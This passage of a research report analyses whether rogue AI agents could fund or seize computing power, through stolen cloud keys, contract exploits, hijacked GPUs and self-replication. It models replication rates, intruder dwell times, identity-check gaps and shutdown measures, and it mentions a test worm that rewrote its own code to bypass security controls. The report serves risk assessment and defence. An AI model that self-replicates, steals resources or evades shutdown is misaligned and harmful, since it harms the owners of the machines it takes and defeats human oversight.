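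Parks boasted in a video that he had spent ten days writing "a really nice crypto script" and then hadn't worked for the rest of the year. He was promoting himself as a cryptocurrency influencer, so he may have exaggerated how easy it was. But if he was roughly right, the scheme took little programming, and how large it grew and how long it lasted depended on what he told the providers.

An agent could write emails like Parks's, but it would have more trouble supplying a registered company or a person to take a phone call if a provider asked for either. Without the higher service levels and delayed bills, Parks would have had only what the providers give an ordinary new customer, and probably only until the first bills went unpaid. His case is therefore weak evidence for what an agent could take by technical means, and better evidence that a thief who can talk to providers gets much more.

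### Stolen access to AI models

Some thieves steal access to AI models without taking over the hardware that runs them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members used stolen customer keys to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. They altered the capabilities of the AI services and resold access, with instructions for making harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, a purely technical step that required no contact with the customers.

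Other thieves steal session tokens, which let the holder act as a logged-in user. Sellers openly advertise stolen tokens for AI services on underground forums, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*. Okta sells login security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it shows screenshots of the advertisements.

An agent that relied on stolen access to a model would depend on the model's provider, which can block it. An agent that already ran on its own weights could use a stolen key to send a stronger closed model only the problems it couldn't solve itself. Losing the key would make it less capable but wouldn't shut it down. The closed model's provider may still be watching for misuse, though. Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that its customers' keys were being misused, and it sued ten people that December.

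The forums also show that stolen access can be sold. But to earn money from it, an agent would have to find criminal customers, convince them and keep them supplied.

### How long intruders keep their access

The newest broad figures come from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for companies. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Koreans working in companies' IT departments, the median was 122 days. Victims first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

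These figures cover intrusions of every kind, but only those that somebody eventually discovered. An agent that uses a victim's graphics processors may be discovered in less than fourteen days, because a large model would take up memory and processing time that the owner probably wants. A spy who copies documents, by contrast, leaves the victim's machines working as before. Ordinary office computers often sit idle, so an agent could hide on them much more easily.

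The bill for a cloud account can reveal the theft. Customers can ask their provider to warn them when spending passes a chosen limit, and even those who don't will see the charges eventually. Parks could put off the providers' questions because he was their customer. A thief using somebody else's account can't do this, because the real customer knows the machines are unauthorised and can delete them and cancel the stolen login. The intruder in Amazon's case had made its machines harder to delete automatically and created an extra login, but these measures only add steps to the clean-up. AWS also advises customers to replace long-lasting keys with temporary ones, which will usually have expired by the time a thief finds them in an old file.

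Some intruders stay much longer. Kutscher describes malware called BRICKSTORM that remained for nearly 400 days on devices such as those that connect remote staff to a company's network. Security software usually can't run on these devices, and the malware routinely survived restarts and ordinary clean-up. The devices have too little storage to hold the weights of a useful model, so an agent would have to run its model elsewhere. But it could use one of them to get back into a network after losing its other machines.

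### Identity checks on people who rent computers

Whether an agent could rent computing power openly depends partly on what cloud companies must ask their customers. The United States has considered a general identity rule for several years. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the proposed rule would require American cloud providers to keep track of all customers' identities, verify those of foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers ran similar checks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, dates the proposal to 29 January 2024 and lists it as not enacted.

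In 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final rule as unpublished. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it would have good reason to announce that the rule was in force. After publication, providers would have a year to comply. Even then, the rule's verification requirement would probably have missed Parks, who lived in Nebraska.

A different American rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop customers getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or ultimately owned from, China and 24 other places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote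 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 processors.

An agent that rented two H100s, enough for Qwen3.5-122B, would use about 0.25 per cent of that amount. The rule also takes into account where the customer's owners are, and it would not obviously apply to an agent posing as a small firm in France. Data centres in places such as Europe may continue to use American chips for ordinary customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

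The rule could still make anonymous renting harder as a side effect. Suppliers must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people in the restricted countries own or control any of them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Data centres have to ask customers who owns them to answer these questions, so some may start asking everyone, including small customers. Katten advises data centres to screen customers and their owners, ask what they will use the computers for, and include the right to audit and suspend them in contracts.

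How long the rule will last is uncertain, because a court might find that BIS lacks the power to impose parts of it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not in itself subject to export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

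Nvidia may be adding checks of its own. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that the company wants to see smaller cloud firms' customer lists, and how much capacity each customer needs, before it allocates scarce processors. Nvidia declined to comment. A listed customer may not be a real business, but a rental firm that wants more chips would have a reason to turn away customers it can't account for.

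Ordinary servers are easier to rent without attracting this kind of attention, because the chip rule covers only advanced processors. None of these checks would directly stop an agent that hijacked a cloud account, because the account's real owner has already passed any checks the provider makes. If the checks make renting harder, a stolen login with access to graphics processors may become more useful to an agent than the money to rent them.

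## Whether theft could pay for hosting, and copies outrun shutdown

A rogue agent that relies on theft can keep running either by stealing enough money to rent computers or by seizing new computers faster than defenders take back the old ones. Working out whether either is feasible takes only simple arithmetic, but tests and past crimes provide only some of the numbers needed.

### Paying the rent

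An agent has to earn at least its rent on average to stay on rented computers. Air and colleagues put the cloud price of one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, and that of a pair of H100s at $5 to $8 an hour.

| | One A100 | Two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Model it can run | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| Rent for a month of 720 hours | $720–1,440 | $3,600–5,760 |
| Time that $218 buys | 109–218 hours | 27–44 hours |
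| Time that $22,000 buys | 15–31 months | 4–6 months |

GPT-5 made a simulated profit of $218 from searching 2,849 new smart contracts. That would pay to run one copy of an agent on an A100 for about five to nine days. GPT-5 is a closed model that an agent couldn't host, and it is probably better at this work than any model that fits on one A100. It also had starting capital.

However, the $218 is what remained after $3,476 in usage fees, and a self-hosting agent would pay rent instead of those fees. The rent should therefore be compared with the full $3,694 that the search brought in. In Gervais and Zhou's tests, an average run took between 6 and 34 minutes, depending on the model. At those speeds, an agent working through the contracts one at a time would need about 285 to 1,610 hours, which would cost between $285 and $3,230 on an A100. The search would therefore cover its rent if the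 smaller model found the same two flaws. If it found only one, worth the average of the two, the result could range from a profit of about $1,600 to a loss of about $1,400. It might well find none, since Peng's agents failed in all 110 attempts on unfamiliar contracts.

*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a graphics processor costs $1 an hour and an agent can continuously earn that much, the number of agents would grow roughly exponentially, although it would probably level off. But each new copy would also have to earn $1 an hour, and copies of the same model will tend to find the same security flaws.

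The income doesn't have to be continuous, either. The recent thefts in SCONE-bench averaged about $22,000, excluding the two richest contracts, and one theft of that size a year would cover the rent of an A100. The agent would need enough savings, or a replica in storage, to last until the next theft.

The total amount stolen limits how many copies could pay for their hosting through theft. Contract exploits brought in at most about $210 million in the first half of 2026. If agents had stolen all of it and spent it on renting A100s, they could have kept between 24,000 and 49,000 running for those six months. With 1% of the money, they could have kept 240 to 490 running. These figures don't account for frozen coins, failed searches or any rise in rents. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents had risen by 40% by April 2026. Another rise of that size would take the highest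 monthly figure in the table to about $8,100.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay raises a more basic objection. Companies could run similar agents lawfully and expand for as long as it was profitable, which would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the computing. A rogue agent selling the same services would then make no profit. This argument applies less to theft, because a thief doesn't sell anything, but lawful agents searching for security flaws would still find some of them first.

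### Copying faster than defenders can respond

An agent that seizes its computers doesn't pay rent, but it loses machines as owners discover it. Whether its numbers grow depends on the average number of working copies that each copy makes before defenders shut it off:

R = n × q × p

Here n is the number of targets a copy attacks in its lifetime, q is the share of targets that have both a suitable graphics processor and a usable flaw, and p is the success rate on those targets. The population grows only if R is greater than 1, the same rule epidemiologists use for infectious diseases.

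| Share of targets that are suitable (q) | Attempts needed if p = 33% | Attempts needed if p = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than 3 | 17 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 1,700 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 17,000 |

Both values of p, 33% for Qwen3.6-27B and 6% for Qwen3.5-122B on its third hop, come from Palisade's tests on easy, undefended targets. Counting refusals as failures would lower them to 27% and about 1%. Nobody has measured q, or measured n against defenders trying to keep it low.

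We can roughly estimate n from how long each attempt takes and how long a copy survives. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If an attempt takes an hour and a copy survives for 14 days, the median time that intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's cases, the copy could make 336 attempts. If 1% of targets were suitable, R would be about 1.1 at the higher success rate and 0.2 at the lower one. An owner might notice a busy graphics processor much sooner, though, and if the copy survived for only three days, R would be 0.24 even at the higher rate. But an agent wouldn't spend an hour on every unsuitable machine, and if it could rule most of them out in a few minutes, it could try many more.

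Growth would also be fragile if R were only slightly above 1. Suppose the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1. A line that starts from a single copy would then die out about 82% of the time, compared with about 20% if the average were 2. Even at 1.1, releasing 20 copies at once would give about a 98% chance that at least one line survives, but only if the lines fail independently. A single update might stop all copies of a model if they use the same software and attack the same flaws.

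The worm that Guan and colleagues built provides a partial check on p. Its individual attacks gained control of the target 44% of the time. In a separate test on machines with graphics processors, the worm installed a full replica, including the model, in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Multiplying the two rates gives about 30%, close to the 33% for Qwen3.6-27B. These targets were also undefended, so the agreement is weak evidence for the value of p on better-defended machines.

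The worm's week-long runs are less informative about growth. All the copies used a shared pool of processors for their reasoning, so the runs didn't test whether the worm could supply its own computing power as it spread. The number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line and then levelled off, whereas a population with a constant R above 1 should grow faster and faster. The network had only 33 machines, so the worm may have run short of easy targets before any acceleration became visible.

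An agent could also combine the two routes. If each copy seized an average of 0.6 machines and rented another 0.5 with stolen money before defenders shut it off, the total would be 1.1 machines per copy, so the population would grow even though neither method could sustain it alone.

### The best thieves are the hardest to host

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of Palisade's runs, but the model it installed was Qwen, whose weights are public. If an agent obtained the weights of a closed model, and they took up 5 terabytes (a size chosen only for illustration), it would need at least eight servers with eight H100s each to run it. At Palisade's prices, those 64 H100s would cost between $115,000 and $184,000 a month, and $218 would pay for about an hour.

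An agent that spreads by hijacking machines benefits from a more skilled model only if enough machines can run it. Raising p from 33% to 81% multiplies R by about 2.4, so the stronger model spreads faster only if it can run on more than about 41% of the machines that could run the weaker one. Almost none of those machines could run a model that needed 64 linked processors. A large model might still be worth its rent for stealing money, even if it spreads slowly, because one rich contract can be worth more than all the others together.

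The trade-off may ease as open-weight models improve. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking ability, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

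These figures may be too small. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It adds that some of the difference may arise because testers often use open models through outside companies that run them badly. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American test found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to be the best open-weight model at hacking, but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from developing exploits.

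Even with a short lag, hosting would remain a problem, because the strongest open-weight models generally need several processors. Progress in small models matters more for an agent with little money. Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B has fewer than 40 billion parameters, which Epoch AI treats as the limit for a top consumer graphics card. If Palisade's results held on such cards, an agent could use gaming computers as well as data-centre servers, and q would rise. This is a guess, because Palisade ran the model only on data-centre processors.

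### Using somebody else's model

An agent could avoid hosting a model by sending its requests to one that somebody else runs. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay from March 2026, considers agents built on OpenClaw, a free harness. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one of these agents from another, while a large model's weights might take up a terabyte. In about a second, an agent could copy its text files to a new server on a cheap or free hosting service, and then run the harness there.

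Nearly any server would be suitable, so q would be much higher and copying would rarely fail. But the model's provider could still cut off every copy at once. Estimating R from a copy's average lifetime would then be misleading, because a population could grow quickly for weeks and then disappear within hours.

*Personality self-replicators* also suggests that hosting companies could shut down the servers, financial firms could block the funds, and defenders could exploit security flaws in the harness. According to the essay, none of these methods is likely to work every time, because an agent could change hosting companies, currencies or models, and providers of closed models will have less control as open ones improve. Its example is Emotet, criminal malware that was spreading again within a year after police from eight countries seized its servers in 2021. Even so, the essay considers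 such agents much less dangerous than models that copy their own weights, and more like computer viruses.

In early 2026, open models were a weak fallback for rogue agents because they still had trouble with long tasks. The few companies with capable models could therefore have stopped most such agents. AISI's later tests on simulated networks suggest that open models still had this problem by the summer, but to a lesser degree.

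### Renting, seizing and policing processors

Participants in AI safety forums disagree about whether it would be easier for rogue agents to rent processors or seize them, and whether anybody could stop them from renting. Some think that governments could not stop agents from stealing money but could fairly easily stop them from spending it on computing, partly because an operation becomes easier to detect as it grows. Others reply that a great many processors, including gaming cards, are untracked, and that many companies rent them out with very few checks. One participant reported renting three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check, which would provide enough memory for a model of nearly 2 terabytes.

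Much of the argument that policing rogue agents would be ineffective depends on people helping them by buying hardware in shops, setting up companies on their behalf, or installing machines in ordinary offices. An agent that is bad at dealing with people would lose most of these options and would have to rent online. Supporters of the argument accept that governments could keep rogue agents away from most of the world's processors, and claim only that it would be hard to shut them out completely.

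A commenter on the LessWrong essay thought agents could get more computing power than the AI companies have by seizing machines, perhaps more than 90% of the internet. That is hard to believe for the near future, because most machines on the internet can't run a strong model and the owners of large clusters can afford to defend them. An agent could control most of the world's computers and still have little computing power suitable for running a strong model.

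Proposals to control the rental of computing power usually start with identity checks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends that cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work platforms run strong identity checks on customers or require proof that they are human. But many proposals target large customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require checks on customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, to help control who can train advanced AI. A rogue agent that rented one or two processors would probably fall far below any such threshold. A hundred copies with separate accounts at different companies might also stay below it, unless the companies could tell that the accounts were linked.

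Monitoring the chips themselves would deal better with small users. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of how countries could enforce an AI treaty, finds that if dangerous work came to need much smaller facilities, it would still be feasible to prevent uncontrolled acquisition of computing resources, but not to find hidden capacity. Inspectors would monitor each chip individually in facilities already under control, so a lower limit would not by itself weaken the system there. The scheme covers only specialised AI chips, not older or general-purpose ones without built-in security. It also assumes an international agreement that does not exist. If countries adopted one, rogue agents would have a strong reason to move to the chips it left out.

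Cloud companies can already see much of the evidence an investigator would need to find an AI system that had escaped control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines whether public information could reveal such a system, and finds that some of the most useful signs, such as unusual use of processors and attempts to copy weights out of a company, appear only in private records. Outsiders would need laws or incentives that made companies share those records.

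Renting servers is probably easier than hijacking them at present if an agent runs only a few copies of itself. It can pay for a server with the right processors, whereas it may have to try breaking into hundreds of machines before it finds one. As the number of copies grows, companies have more payments and patterns of use to notice, so hijacking becomes relatively more attractive. The processor shortage makes both methods harder. A rental company with a queue of customers loses little by turning away one that won't identify itself, and owners leave fewer good processors idle for an intruder to use unnoticed.

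Where the copies run also affects how hard they are to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

### Whether the flaws would run out

Every successful theft or break-in gives somebody a reason to fix a flaw, so a population of agents might use up its targets. In the growth formula, q would fall as the easiest machines were taken or repaired. Defenders would have to remove two thirds of the suitable targets to bring R down from 3 to 1, but only about 9% to bring it down from 1.1 to 1.

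New flaws would replace some of the old ones. Guan and colleagues' worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws had become public only in April and May 2026. With only a single document of public instructions, it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on two of these flaws, both in Linux. Many owners are also slow to install fixes. The destructive worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread in 2017 through a flaw for which a fix had been available for months.

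Careless settings and weak passwords won't run out either, because people keep creating them. The worm exploited such weaknesses about as often as documented software flaws (55% and 52% of the time, with each target weighted equally).

Agents are therefore unlikely to run out of vulnerable computers in general, but they could run short of ones with good graphics processors. Those machines are expensive, so their owners have more reason to maintain them, and if some discovered that an agent had hijacked their machines, the others would probably check theirs.

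### Whether defenders would stay ahead

Defenders can use AI models to find flaws in their own systems, and they usually get the strongest models first. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar skills become available without safeguards. Guan and colleagues suggest defenders could adapt their worm to find and repair the weaknesses it would otherwise exploit.

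This advantage helps only people who use it. A company with a security team can scan its network with the newest model and fix what it finds within weeks, but the owner of a neglected server may never do so, however long the lag. If the best-equipped owners also have most of the good processors, their fixes could greatly reduce q, though the small companies and individuals who leave a server exposed would remain the easiest targets.

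Air and colleagues argue that after a break-in, new copies of an agent would appear faster than security teams could respond by hand. That is true of a network like theirs, which is full of suitable targets. If an agent had to work through hundreds of machines to make one copy, defenders would have days between copies, and automatic alarms could shorten their response.

### How dangerous a few survivors would be

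The LessWrong essay argues that an agent would be nearly impossible to eradicate once it could pay for itself and avoid detection, because a single surviving copy could spread again. A copy could lie dormant on a private computer, and people could download the model and restart it.

However, survival in one place would not be enough to make the population grow. If defenders had pushed R below 1, a hidden copy that resumed its attacks would, on average, fail to replace itself. It would have to wait for new flaws, cheaper processors or a better model. If anyone can download the model, removing the last rogue copy doesn't remove the danger, because somebody can release another. Surviving copies add to that danger mainly through what they have collected, such as money, stolen logins and access to machines.

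A few copies could still do serious harm. One person using Claude attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month, and an agent of similar skill might do comparable damage from a single server. That would make it about as dangerous as the capable criminal gangs that police and companies already deal with.

It is much harder to show that a few copies could grow into a threat to society as a whole. One commenter on the essay argued that rogue agents would have to hide from the authorities while improving as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. Meanwhile, people would be giving millions of other AI systems access to more sensitive work. Another commenter replied that agents good at hacking could steal the companies' advances. But running a stolen frontier model would take hardware that small, hidden groups of agents lack.

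The LessWrong essay and *Personality self-replicators* add that natural selection would favour the agents best at surviving and spreading, so later generations might be more dangerous than the first. Guan and colleagues didn't tell their worm to improve itself, but it occasionally rewrote its own code to get past security controls. Selection could act on such changes if copies passed them on. But the worm reached at most seven generations, far too few to show whether useful changes would accumulate or whether most altered copies would stop working.
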